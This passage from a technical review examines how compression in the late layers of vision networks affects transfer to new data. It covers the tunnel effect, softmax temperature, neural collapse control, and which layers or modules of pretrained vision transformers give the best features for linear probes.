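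Among probes fitted on several other datasets, those for STL-10 lost the least accuracy in the tunnel. STL-10 is the closest of these datasets to the original task, sharing nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, although its images come from ImageNet. The small loss on STL-10 is what one would expect if compression mainly removes differences that the source labels don't require.

### A broader test

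The 2023 experiments used 32-pixel images and at most 100 classes. A year later, in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues tested whether the effect was universal. They trained 64 networks from the VGG, ResNet and vision transformer families on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For each network, they fitted linear probes to the source data and to eight other datasets, including birds, flowers, pets and aircraft, for a total of 8,604 probes. They again trained each probe on the dataset it was tested on.

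Their first objection concerned the definition of the tunnel. In a 17-layer VGG trained on 32-pixel images, source accuracy reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, but accuracy on the other datasets had been falling since layer 9. They proposed three measures based on target accuracy:

- **Share retained:** r = 100 × (accuracy at the penultimate layer ÷ accuracy at the best layer). If the best layer scores 50% and the penultimate one 40%, r is 80%.
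- **Correlation:** the correlation between source and target accuracy across layers. A tunnel lowers it, because source accuracy keeps rising while target accuracy falls.
- **Alignment:** (source accuracy − chance) × (target accuracy − chance). With accuracies of 0.80 and 0.50 and chance levels of 0.01 and 0.10, this is 0.79 × 0.40 = 0.32.

Alignment doesn't compare layers, so a network can improve on it just by becoming more accurate. The share retained is the most direct measure of a tunnel. It changed as follows:

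| Change in training or design | Retained before | Retained after |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 classes to 100, with 10,000 images in total | 29.6% | 79.6% |
| From 100 images per class to 700, with 100 classes | 79.6% | 77.2% |
| Adding random crops and flips (augmentation) | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| From 32-pixel to 224-pixel images | 68.6% | 78.4% |
| From 11 to 17 layers in a VGG | 89.2% | 69.4% |
| Removing early pooling steps in VGGs for 32-pixel images | 64.9% | 84.4% |

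The class-count result supports the compression account. The number of images stayed the same, but a network with 100 classes has to preserve more differences between them. Adding more images of the same classes had little effect.

Greater depth also reduced absolute accuracy on other datasets. With augmentation and 224-pixel images, the 17-layer VGG was more accurate than the 11-layer one on ImageNet-100 (86.3% against 83.0%), but less accurate on average across the eight other datasets (51.9% against 53.9%).

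The resolution effect had exceptions. Without augmentation, the penultimate layer of a small vision transformer retained 95% of the best layer's accuracy when the network was trained on 32-pixel images, but only 64% when it was trained on 224-pixel images. The penultimate layer's average accuracy was about 32% in both cases. The low-resolution network retained a higher share only because its best layer was less accurate, so a high share is not enough to show that the features are good.

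Harun, Lee and colleagues called a tunnel strong when a network retained less than 80% on average, medium from 80% to 90%, weak from 90% to 95%, and negligible above that. Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels, 13 medium, 8 weak and 4 negligible. These counts don't measure how common tunnels are in practice, because the researchers deliberately included many small images and left out augmentation in half the runs.

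The paper also probed eight widely used models trained on the full ImageNet. Four vision transformers and two ConvNeXts, a newer kind of convolutional network, retained 95% to 99.7% on average, which counts as no tunnel. The other two models, both ResNet-50s, retained 82% and 86%. The paper calls their tunnels weak, but they are medium by its own thresholds.

Results differ greatly between targets, which the averages don't show. The next table covers the ResNet-50 trained with labels. Its best-layer figures are calculated from the reported accuracy and share retained.

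| Target | Accuracy at penultimate layer | Share retained | Implied accuracy at best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 88.1% | 96.7% | 91% |
| ImageNet-R (ImageNet classes in other styles) | 47.0% | 92.0% | 51% |
| Bird species | 45.7% | 73.9% | 62% |
| Flower species | 60.0% | 65.7% | 91% |
| Aircraft models | 17.2% | 37.3% | 46% |

New classes alone don't predict the loss, since NINCO has only new classes and showed very little loss. The loss was greatest where the target required fine distinctions, such as between two aircraft that ImageNet would place in the same class. A larger 2026 survey of transformers did find losses in late layers, so the near-absence of tunnels here may not generalise to other pretrained models.

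### The revised hypothesis and the dispute over forgetting

Harun, Lee and colleagues kept the division into two parts but made its position depend on the data. In their version, the first K of a network's N layers build separable features and the rest form the tunnel. K grows with the diversity of the training inputs, and with enough diversity K = N, so there is no tunnel. A starting point that depends on the data fits the 2023 finding that extra layers lengthened the tunnel without moving its start. The researchers describe K as "proportional" to diversity, but they have no single measure of diversity that could test an exact proportion.

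The two groups disagree more sharply about whether the tunnel learns anything specific to a task. Both trained a network on half of a dataset's classes (the first task) and then on the other half (the second), which normally makes it forget the first half. They then combined the early layers saved after one task with the late layers saved after the other. The table shows accuracy on the first task. The ImageNet-100 results use 224-pixel images. For the last two rows, the researchers refitted the model on first-task data.

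| Early layers from | Late layers from | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 (2023) | ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Task 1 | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Task 1 | Task 2 | 92.5% | 54.3% |
| Task 2 | Task 2 | 50.8% | 20.4% |
| Task 2 | Task 1 | 50.7% | 21.6% |
| Task 2 | Task 1, refitted | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| Task 2 | None, refitted | 74.4% | 52.5% |

In the 2023 experiment, exchanging the late layers had almost no effect, and removing them helped recover performance on the first task. Masarczyk and colleagues concluded that these layers, which they call the tunnel, compress features in the same way for any task and that forgetting happens in the early layers. Harun, Lee and colleagues concluded that the late layers had learned something essential, because in their 2024 experiment exchanging them lowered performance by 20 points and removing them hurt recovery.

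Both results may be right for their own networks. Masarczyk and colleagues found that late layers stopped being interchangeable when the two tasks had different numbers of classes, and that a narrow VGG-13 behaved differently from a wide one. In the 2024 experiment, Harun, Lee and colleagues also located the tunnel using the 2023 accuracy rule, which they consider unreliable. The layers they exchanged could therefore have included some that were still building features.

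### Raising the softmax temperature

All these comparisons leave open whether compression causes the poor transfer. Changing the number of classes or the resolution changes what a network learns as well as how much it compresses. An experiment that alters compression while keeping the data and architecture fixed is better evidence. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, did this with the temperature T in the function that turns a network's final scores, or logits, into probabilities:

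p_i = exp(e_i/T) / Σ_k exp(e_k/T).

With logits of 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.88 at T = 1 but 0.505 at T = 100. A network that trains at a high temperature starts out close to uniform guessing, and it can lower its loss only by making the logits much larger. The 2025 paper traces how this leads to compression:

1. The logits are the product of the last layer's weights and its input features. They grow fastest when the weights amplify the directions in which the features already vary most.
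2. The same alignment develops in several layers at once, so the growth multiplies. If ten layers each double one direction and leave the others unchanged, that direction grows 1,024-fold.
3. The other directions become negligible by comparison, and numerical rank falls.
4. The gradient for a layer's weights cannot have a higher rank than that layer's input. Compressed features therefore produce updates in only a few directions, which makes recovery difficult.

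The softmax lets the network classify well despite the low rank. Suppose the classes are points around a circle, and each class is scored by how closely an image's position lines up with its point. The logits then have rank 2 however many classes there are, but scaling them up makes the correct class's probability approach 1. Trained networks have ranks far above 2, but their ranks can fall well below the C − 1 of neural collapse. The paper calls this tendency rank-deficit bias.

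The next table compares networks trained at ordinary and high temperatures. "Accuracy lost" is how much accuracy falls from the best layer to the last, as a share of the best layer's accuracy, for probes trained and tested on each new dataset. These datasets included SVHN (photographs of house numbers) for the CIFAR networks and CIFAR-100 for the networks trained on the full ImageNet.

| Network and source | Accuracy lost, ordinary | Accuracy lost, high temperature | Rank of logits, ordinary | Rank of logits, high temperature |
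|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 29% | 54% | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 16% | 51% | 99 | 72 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 5% | 50% | 99 | 27 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5% | 22% | 947 | 128 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 58% | 53% | 73 | 45 |

High temperature made the last-layer features of every ResNet transfer worse. It also created a tunnel, as measured by source accuracy. The ResNets reached 99% of their final source accuracy 67% to 85% of the way through their layers at high temperature, but only at the last layer at the ordinary temperature.

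Masarczyk and colleagues changed only the temperature for the CIFAR networks. For ImageNet, they also adjusted the learning rate and the number of training passes to compensate for slower learning. Differences in data or architecture therefore don't explain the effect, so these experiments provide stronger causal evidence than the earlier correlations.

However, the rank of the logits is a poor guide to the damage. In a finer series of experiments with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, temperatures of 1, 10, 100 and 200 led to accuracy losses of 12%, 37%, 49% and 50%, while the rank was 99, 99, 90 and 61. Most of the loss came before the rank had changed much. Compression inside the network could still be responsible, because features can become very uneven before any direction falls below the threshold. But temperature alters the whole course of training, so the experiments don't isolate compression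 from other changes in the features.

VGG-19 changed little because it had already collapsed at the ordinary temperature. Its logits at the start of training are orders of magnitude smaller than a ResNet's, which has much the same effect as a high temperature. Lowering the temperature to compensate reduced the collapse or moved it to later layers. This helps explain why the 2023 experiments found such long tunnels in VGG-19.

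Smaller starting weights had a similar effect in MLPs, giving smaller logits and a lower final rank. When Masarczyk and colleagues adjusted the temperature to equalise the logits' starting size, the networks ended with nearly the same rank. Adding layer normalisation prevented the rank collapse even when the logits started small. With a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy, the temperature effect was milder, and the accuracy lost by ResNet-34 rose from 10% to 20%.

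### Using collapse to detect unfamiliar classes

Compression can also help a network detect unfamiliar classes. If each familiar class occupies a tight cluster, an image from an unfamiliar class is more likely to fall outside all of them. A common measure of this detection is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a detector gives a random familiar image a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 and shown CIFAR-10 images, high temperature raised AUROC from 62% to 76%. For a vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset, it rose only from 92% to 94%. In *Unpacking Softmax*, networks that were better at detecting new classes tended to transfer less well to them.

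Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tried to avoid this trade-off by controlling collapse separately in two parts of one network. The encoder, the feature extractor g, is meant to keep its features diverse enough for transfer. The first two layers of the head, called the projector, are meant to collapse those features for detection.

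To keep the encoder's features apart, they added a loss for each training batch of N images:

−(1/N) Σ_n log(distance from image n to its nearest neighbour).

The distances are between features scaled to length 1. A nearest neighbour at 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.01 contributes 4.6. The loss grows without limit as points merge, so they cannot collapse completely. With 100 classes and 512 images per batch, each image has about four others of its class in the batch, so the loss mainly discourages collapse within classes. Batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from the whole batch, was also replaced with group normalisation, which treats each image separately.

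The projector's weights are fixed throughout training in the symmetrical arrangement of neural collapse. Its output also has length 1, which further encourages collapse.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan trained networks on ImageNet-100 with 224-pixel images and tested them on eight datasets of new classes. Transfer error is the error of a probe trained on the target dataset. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

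| Network | Transfer error, ordinary | Transfer error, controlled | Detection error, ordinary | Detection error, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 49.5% | 41.9% | 94.9% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 49.4% | 47.7% | 97.4% | 69.7% |
| Small vision transformer | 52.7% | 52.6% | 90.2% | 83.2% |

Error on the source classes rose by less than one point in each network. Performance depended heavily on which layers supplied the head's features. In the controlled VGG17, transfer error was 41.9% for a probe on the encoder and 66.4% for one on the projector. Detection was worse on the encoder, with an error of 87.6% compared with 65.1% on the projector.

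The detection gains are smaller than they look, because a detector that guessed at random would have an error of 95%. The ordinary VGG17 and ResNet-18 were therefore no better than chance, and the controlled networks still accepted about two thirds of the unfamiliar images.

It is also unclear how much of the better transfer came from preventing collapse. When VGG17 kept batch normalisation but had all the other changes, its transfer error was 52.0%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 49.5%. Group normalisation reduced collapse in the encoder, but it may have helped transfer in other ways. The frozen projector had a clearer effect on detection, since making it trainable raised the error from 65.1% to 74.0%. The transformer fits the account less well, because its controlled version detected new classes better than the ordinary one even though its projector was slightly less collapsed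 on the main measure.

Harun and colleagues state that by generalisation they mean transfer to new classes, not recognition of the same classes under noise or corruption. Their detection results are also limited to new classes, so they don't contradict the finding that middle transformer blocks best separate corrupted or restyled images from ordinary ones. A corrupted image of a dog still shows a dog, so a layer that encodes only the class would not separate it from ordinary images of dogs.

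### Does compression explain spurious correlations?

None of these experiments tests the effect of a spurious correlation. In 2024, Harun, Lee and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet studied the tunnel effect on biased datasets. Other results give only indirect evidence, which differs between datasets.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, probes trained on balanced target data do almost as well at the last layer as at earlier layers, so compression has not destroyed the feature that identifies the right class. Full neural collapse can't be the explanation either. Kirichenko and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy by training a new linear head on rebalanced training images. If all training waterbirds had shared one point in feature space, whatever their background, the new head would have had nothing to correct.

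On Coloured MNIST, a probe on an earlier layer of Uselis and Oh's ResNet did far better than one on the last layer, even with ample target labels, so the last layer had lost usable information about the digit's shape. Because colour predicts the label in training, the network can fit the training data even if its late layers discard some of this information. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a more extreme case, using images that combined a digit and a vehicle. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, a new head could not recover the vehicle from the final features. They did not probe earlier layers, so the network may never have learned to recognise the vehicle, rather than losing that information in its late layers.

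Compression could also cause failures without removing information. Suppose the last layer encodes both bird and background but has stretched the background direction fivefold. A head trained with a penalty on squared weights can then get one unit of score from the background with a weight of 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the penalty. Getting the same score from the bird takes a weight of 1, which adds 1. A head trained on biased source data would therefore rely mostly on the background, but training on balanced target data would correct this. This would produce the pattern seen on Waterbirds, where source-trained probes lose much more accuracy than target-trained ones. However, no one has shown that late layers stretch the spurious direction more than the useful one.

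Researchers could test these explanations by training the same network on Waterbirds at several temperatures and fitting source-trained and target-trained probes at every layer. If uneven scaling is the cause, more compression should widen the gap between the two kinds of probe at the last layer. If compression destroys information about the bird, the target-trained probes should also fail at that layer. If neither happens, the explanation for Waterbirds is probably the head's training data or the final averaging over the image grid.

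## Surveys of large pretrained vision models

Most of the compression experiments used networks trained to recognise one fixed set of classes. But people usually apply a large pretrained vision model to a new task, freezing the model and fitting a head on their own labelled data. In this setting, "out-of-distribution" means unlike the pretraining data, and the split is the point where the head takes the model's features as input. The heads are target-trained unless stated otherwise.

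By 2025, researchers disagreed about which vision models have their best features before the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues (2025) found that intermediate layers had an advantage only in an autoregressive vision model, which learns by predicting an image piece by piece. In the other vision transformers they tested, accuracy rose towards the last layers, so they attributed the advantage to autoregressive training. Uselis and Oh's results on corrupted images suggested that the advantage is not limited to autoregressive models, although their gains for transformers were small.

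In March 2026, Odonnat and colleagues pointed out that Skean and colleagues had tested the vision models only on ImageNet, which was part of the models' pretraining data. They called distribution shift the "primary cause" of the decline they had found in a vision transformer's last layers. But they did not measure shift directly, and instead ranked datasets by the model's accuracy after fine-tuning. In the comparison they ran for their November survey, that accuracy was 99.2% on flowers, 99.0% on CIFAR-10, 97.2% on low-contrast CIFAR-10 and 89.6% on CIFAR-10 with speckle noise. Noise hides detail regardless of the pretraining data, so the ranking doesn't separate unfamiliar images from difficult ones.

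### Inside a transformer block

The November survey also looks inside each block. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. ViT-L, a model with 307 million weights, has 24 blocks and turns a 224-pixel image into 196 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers each. Many models add a CLS token, which belongs to no patch and serves as a summary of the image. Each block contains eight operations, which Odonnat and colleagues call modules:

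| Module | Output | Numbers per token in ViT-L |
|---|---|---|
| LN1 | The block's input, normalised | 1,024 |
| MHA | Information that attention gathers from other tokens | 1,024 |
| RC1 | The block's input plus the MHA output | 1,024 |
| LN2 | RC1, normalised | 1,024 |
| FC1 | First linear layer of the feedforward network, applied to LN2 | 4,096 |
| Act | FC1 after a nonlinear activation function | 4,096 |
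| FC2 | Second linear layer, applied to Act | 1,024 |
| RC2 | RC1 plus the FC2 output | 1,024 |

RC2 is the residual stream after the block, where researchers usually attach a probe. Some larger models use a gated feedforward network, which multiplies the activation by a second linear projection of the same input. In those models, Act means the product.

Probing Act splits the network in an unusual way, because Act receives only what the feedforward network extracts from RC1, while RC1 itself takes a separate path to the block's output. A cut between blocks passes everything the lower layers computed to the head.

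### Three gains over the last layer

Odonnat and colleagues averaged each module's output over the patch tokens and fitted a linear classifier to the result. Their baseline is the residual stream after the last block. Writing acc(ℓ, m) for the test accuracy of a probe on module m at layer ℓ, they define three "oracle" gains:

- **Layer gain:** the highest acc(ℓ, RC2) over all layers, minus the baseline.
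- **Module gain:** the highest acc(last, m) over all modules, minus the baseline.
- **Joint gain:** the highest acc(ℓ, m) over all layers and modules, minus the baseline.

Suppose the baseline is 70%, the best earlier residual stream reaches 72%, the last block's Act reaches 73% and Act at block 18 reaches 76%. If nothing else does better, the gains over the baseline are 2, 3 and 6 points.

None of these gains can be negative, because each search includes the baseline. They also overstate what a user could achieve because the search uses the test data, as it does in Uselis and Oh's ImageNet results. ViT-L has 192 locations to choose from, and three of the datasets are corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 with 2,000 test images each, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.9 points.

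The survey covers 15 models from four families. The ViT models learned from labelled images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned without labels, by matching features across different crops of an image. AIMv2 is autoregressive and learned from images with text. Together the models have 340 blocks, which give 2,720 places to probe. Odonnat and colleagues tested each place on 18 datasets plus 15 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10's test images, making nearly 90,000 evaluations in all. The 18 datasets range from pets, food and aircraft to satellite images, sketches, wildlife-camera photographs and microscope images of cells.

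Across the 270 combinations of model and dataset, module gains were generally larger than layer gains, and joint gains were larger still, reaching about 10 points. The module search had 8 options and the layer search had between 12 and 40, so extra chances to find a lucky result can't explain the larger module gains.

Act was part of the best pair in 64.8% of combinations, followed by LN2 with 9.3%. The usual RC2 had 5.9%. The best depth varied but was most often the last layer, and changing the module there was often enough. On average, the best Act at any depth recovered 78.1% of the joint gain, compared with 31.9% for the best residual stream at any depth.

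These results don't support the explanation that intermediate layers have better features because of autoregressive training. The autoregressive AIMv2 models had average joint gains of 1.5 to 1.8 points, less than the ViT models (3.4 to 4.4) and most DINOv2 models (1.8 to 2.7). On Quickdraw, a set of rough drawings, intermediate layers clearly beat the last layer in all four families, including DINOv3, although the DINOv3 paper had reported that classification accuracy rises smoothly towards the last layer.

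### Why the activation works well

Some of the ranking follows from how the survey builds its features. Averaging tokens and then applying a linear layer gives the same result as applying the layer first. The average of FC2 is therefore a linear function of the average of Act, so a linear probe on Act can make any prediction that a linear probe on FC2 can. In ViT-L, FC2 also reduces 4,096 dimensions to 1,024, so it can lose directions that Act keeps. FC2 was the best module in only 2.2% of combinations.

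The same argument weakens one of the survey's controls. Act has four times as many features as RC2 in ViT-L, which could help a probe by itself, so Odonnat and colleagues compared Act with FC1, which has the same width. In the last block of the four 307-million-weight models, FC1 averaged 0.3 to 1.7 points below the baseline and Act 0.4 to 2.3 points above it. They concluded that width alone doesn't explain the advantage. But the averaged FC1 is a linear function of the averaged LN2, so its 4,096 features in ViT-L vary in at most 1,024 independent directions, while Act can vary in all 4,096. The comparison therefore shows that extra width alone does not help, but it cannot separate the benefit of the nonlinearity from that of having more independent features. A better test would be to reduce Act to 1,024 features, as Uselis and Oh did when they equalised the widths of ResNet layers.

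### A fixed rule and its exceptions

Searching every location is expensive, so Odonnat and colleagues propose a fixed rule, Act@100, which reads Act at 100% depth, in the last block. It beat the baseline in 63.7% of the 270 combinations. The table gives average gains over the 18 datasets, in percentage points, with models ordered from smallest to largest:

| Family | Weights | Act@100 | Best location (joint gain) |
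|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 86M, 307M, 632M | −6.6, +2.3, +3.0 | 3.4, 4.4, 3.9 |
| DINOv2 | 22M, 86M, 307M, 1.1B | +0.7, +1.6, +1.3, +1.1 | 1.8, 2.7, 2.4, 2.3 |
| DINOv3 | 22M, 86M, 307M, 7B | −1.0, −0.3, +0.4, −0.8 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.7, 1.1 |
| AIMv2 | 307M, 632M, 1.2B, 2.7B | +0.7, +0.6, +0.5, +0.5 | 1.8, 1.6, 1.6, 1.5 |

The rule raised average accuracy for every DINOv2 and AIMv2 model but lowered it for three of the four DINOv3 models, including the largest model in the survey. For the smallest ViT, it lowered accuracy on all 18 datasets.

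The survey reports that Act@100 recovers 41.9% of the joint gain on average. In the table, however, the rule gained about 0.3 points out of a possible 2.2 over all 15 models, or roughly an eighth. The 41.9% is an average of separate percentages, and it probably counts a loss as zero recovery. Without the smallest ViT, the rule gained about 0.8 points out of 2.1.

That ViT also explains an apparent conflict with the March study, which used only an 86-million-weight ViT. Odonnat and colleagues found in that study that Act was best in intermediate layers under strong shift and that its accuracy fell sharply in the last layers. With the best layer chosen for each module, Act scored 63.4% on images with speckle noise and RC2 scored 59.8%, but on ordinary CIFAR-10 images Act scored 85.3% and RC2 92.1%. They recommended LN2 as the safer choice for users who can't tell how large the shift is. The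 later advice to use the last block's Act therefore suits many larger models but not the ViT they studied first.

Odonnat and colleagues also chose the rule after seeing which locations did best on these same models and datasets, so its results here are not an independent test. A fair estimate of how well the rule works would need models and datasets that were not used to choose it.

### Does the gain grow with shift?

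To relate the gains to shift, the November survey defines a dataset's "transfer difficulty" as the baseline probe's average error over all 15 models. Joint gains rose with transfer difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.87. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly.)

Part of this relationship is automatic. A probe that already scores 99.6% on flowers can gain at most 0.4 points, while one that scores 60% has far more room to improve. Dividing each gain by the baseline error removes this advantage. The following figures are averages calculated from Odonnat and colleagues' results for the four 307-million-weight models:

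| Dataset | Baseline error | Joint gain, points | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 0.4 | 18% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 2.7% | 1.2 | 44% |
| Sketches | 31% | 3.1 | 10% |
| Aircraft models | 32% | 5.2 | 16% |
| Quickdraw (rough drawings) | 44% | 6.6 | 15% |
| Infographics | 56% | 4.5 | 8% |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | 96% | 4.4 | 5% |

When gains are measured as the share of error removed, they no longer rise with difficulty. RxRx1 has the highest error but the smallest share removed. Choosing a location that adds four points is still useful in practice, but the correlation is weak evidence that unfamiliar data cause the last layer to fail. Difficulty also reflects the number of classes (1,139 in RxRx1) and how similar they are.

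The experiment with corrupted images is more informative because the classes and the underlying photographs stay the same. Odonnat and colleagues trained the probes on clean source images and tested them on five types of corruption at three levels of severity. As severity increased, the joint gain grew and the best depth moved to earlier layers. More room for improvement could explain the larger gain, but not the change in depth. That change, found across 15 transformers, is consistent with Uselis and Oh's finding that discarding the late layers of ResNets helps on corrupted images.

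Gains also shrank as pretraining grew. Odonnat and colleagues measured pretraining by the number of image tokens each family processed:

| Family | Images processed | Tokens processed | Share of error removed by the best location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 1.3 billion | 0.25 trillion | 15.7% |
| DINOv2 | 1.9 billion | 1.75 trillion | 12.1% |
| AIMv2 | 12.3 billion | 3.15 trillion | 10.8% |
| DINOv3 | 4.1 billion | 3.90 trillion | 7.6% |

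They suggest that a model with more pretraining is more likely to have seen images like those in the new task. However, the trend is based on four model families and depends on whether pretraining is measured in tokens or images. DINOv3 had more pretraining than AIMv2 in tokens because it processes ten crops of each image. In images, AIMv2 had three times as much pretraining as DINOv3 but still had larger gains.

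Model size had no statistically significant effect within any family, although three or four sizes per family give the test little power. Odonnat and colleagues are more cautious here than in their March conclusion. They call these findings observational rather than causal, because the families also differ in architecture, training objective and data quality.

### Perception Encoder and the last layer's task

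A model's last layers also specialise in its pretraining task. Meta trained the Perception Encoder family of vision models contrastively, which means the models learned to give an image and its caption similar outputs and mismatched pairs different ones. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) froze the largest model, which has 1.9 billion weights, and tested its layers one by one on many kinds of task.

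The heads were much more powerful than linear probes. The head was a transformer block for classification, a language model for questions about images, and a specialised decoder for finding objects and estimating distances. "Out-of-distribution" here means a different kind of task from the one in pretraining, with the head trained for the new task.

Perception Encoder's best intermediate layers matched or came close to AIMv2 on language tasks and DINOv2 on spatial tasks such as detection and tracking, where those two models are among the leaders. On almost all of these tasks, performance fell rapidly between those layers and the output. Bolya and colleagues call the last layer "abysmal" on some tasks, including grounding, where a language model has to locate an object from a description.

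The other two models showed the same pattern on tasks far from their training. DINOv2 peaked before the last layer on questions about images, and AIMv2 did so on tracking and detection. The closer a task was to a model's pretraining, the less performance dropped after the peak. This is further evidence that the effect isn't specific to autoregressive training, since only AIMv2 is autoregressive.

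To find out where the good intermediate features came from, Bolya and colleagues returned to a smaller model with 300 million weights. They had improved its training in a series of steps and saved a version after each one. They froze each version, fitted an object detector to its layers and measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding objects and drawing accurate boxes around them. The best layer's score rose by almost 10 points over the whole series. The last layer's score stopped improving after an early change, which was to start training on small images and increase their size in stages.

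Two of the changes, larger batches and a different optimiser with a higher learning rate, helped the model fit the contrastive loss but did not improve its best layer for detection. Bolya and colleagues conclude that the model needs a substantial "decoder" to turn general features into one summary of the whole image, and that this decoder occupies its last six layers. In this report's terms, those layers behave like part of the head, although they belong to the pretrained network. Taking features from the network's output therefore includes these head-like layers in the extractor.

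With the improved training, detection performance kept improving at the best layer as models grew to 1.9 billion weights, but stagnated at the last layer. Someone who tested only the last layer would wrongly conclude that contrastive models stop learning useful spatial features as they grow.

Bolya and colleagues then retrained the model to bring the intermediate features to its output. For spatial tasks, they trained the last layer partly to reproduce the model's own frozen intermediate features. The resulting model reached 66.0 on the COCO detection benchmark, a record at the time. Instead of choosing an earlier split, a developer can therefore retrain the late layers to make the usual split work.

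The output still worked well for classification. The model averaged 86.6% on ImageNet and variants such as sketches and unusual viewpoints by comparing images with written class names, without any fitted probe. The same output can therefore recognise familiar objects in new styles but still be a poor source of information about their positions. Bolya and colleagues did not compare layers on those variants, so their results do not show whether an earlier layer would do better.

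### Which layer separates unseen classes?

New classes within a familiar domain are a smaller change than a new task. In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) tested six networks pretrained on ImageNet on such classes. They fine-tuned each network on 15 classes and then measured how well every layer separated five unseen ones. In one experiment, the unseen classes were flower species from CIFAR-100. In the other, the networks learned to identify the artists of Chinese calligraphy, and the unseen classes were other artists.

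For their main measure, Dyballa and colleagues sorted the features of images from unseen classes into five clusters without using labels, then scored how well the clusters matched the true classes. The score is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match. The researchers also checked how many of an image's nearest neighbours shared its class, and trained linear probes on 500 labelled images of the unseen classes.

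Dyballa and colleagues found that the best layer varied between networks and was not reliably the earliest or the deepest. In the ordinary vision transformer (ViT), the best layers were in the first third of the network. A pyramid-shaped transformer and PoolFormer, which replaces attention with averaging, did best at intermediate layers. Swin, a transformer that processes images in local windows, did best at its last stage. For a given network, the best layer was usually the same for flowers and calligraphy, so they attribute its position to architecture.

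High accuracy on the familiar classes did not guarantee good features for new ones. On CIFAR-100, ViT and Swin classified the 15 familiar classes with 97% and 95% accuracy, but linear probes on the unseen flowers reached 90% with ViT's features and only 67% with Swin's.

The exact depths are less certain. Dyballa and colleagues show one set of ViT features that scored 0.24 at layer 1, 0.69 at layer 7 and 0.53 at layer 12. The network's average best score on calligraphy was 0.68, so layer 7, which is past the middle, did about as well as the supposed optimum in the first third. They also measured Swin at only five points, so they could have missed a peak inside a stage. Swin's best clustering score on the flowers was 0.04, which is too low for the ranking of its layers by this measure to mean much.

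These networks had also been fine-tuned for 500 epochs on just 15 classes. In Harun and colleagues' experiments, training on fewer classes made late layers transfer worse, so this fine-tuning may have moved the best layer earlier. The November 2026 survey used pretrained models without fine-tuning them and usually found the best Act features in the second half of the network.

### Combining layers

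If the best layer varies with the model and the task, a head can be trained on features from several layers. *Head2Toe* (Evci et al., 2022) connects a linear head to every intermediate node of a network and uses the target labels to select features. It outperformed probes on the last layer alone. According to Odonnat and colleagues, its advantage was larger for data further from the pretraining domain, and having more features did not fully explain this advantage.

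Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, use attention to combine the layers of a frozen vision transformer:

1. After the second normalisation (LN2) in each block, take the CLS token and the average of the patch tokens. A 12-block model gives 24 summaries.
2. For each summary, compute a key and a value, which are two learned linear projections of it.
3. Compare each key with a learned query for the task, and turn the results into weights that add up to 1.
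4. Add the values together in proportion to their weights, and pass the total to a linear classifier.

Because the keys depend on the image, the head can weight the layers differently for each image, whereas a linear head on the joined summaries uses the same weights for all of them.

They tested nine models of three types (ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, an earlier contrastive model) on 20 datasets. The baseline was a linear probe on the last CLS token, and accuracy gave every class equal weight. Averaging their per-dataset results gives the following comparison:

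| What the head reads | Type of head | Average gain, points | Datasets with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last block, CLS and patch average | Linear | 1.3 | 3 |
| Last block, CLS and patch average | Attention | 1.8 | 0 |
| All blocks, CLS and patch average | Linear | 3.8 | 4 |
| Last block, every token | Attention | 5.3 | 3 |
| All blocks, CLS and patch average | Attention | 5.5 | 0 |

The headline gain of 5.5 points comes partly from a more powerful head and the patch averages. With the same attention head and kind of summary, adding the earlier blocks raised the gain from 1.8 to 5.5 points, so about 3.7 points come from depth.

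Reading every token of the last block, without any earlier layers, gave nearly the same average gain as combining layers. The baseline is therefore weak partly because the CLS token discards where things are in the image, much as the final average does in a ResNet. Reading every token did better on fine visual distinctions, gaining 9.3 points on aircraft models compared with 6.4 for combining layers. Combining layers was more consistent overall and did better on retinal photographs, gaining 6.9 points compared with 1.9. In Ciernik and colleagues' first experiments with both together, the results were better than with either alone.

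The gains were also uneven across datasets. Combining layers added 27.3 points on photographed house numbers (SVHN), but only 0.3 on pets and 0.04 on STL-10, where the baseline was already at 99.3%. Without SVHN, the average gain falls from 5.5 to 4.4 points. On tumour images, the simpler linear combination added 5.3 points and attention added 2.9, a difference Ciernik and colleagues attribute to overfitting by the larger head.

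The learned weights varied with the task. For pets and CIFAR images, the head relied mainly on the last layers. For satellite images and facial expressions, it gave more weight to intermediate layers, especially their patch averages. *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers*, the conference version of the work, reports that training the head was 36 times faster than fine-tuning and that the head needed less than 5% as many parameters as the frozen model.

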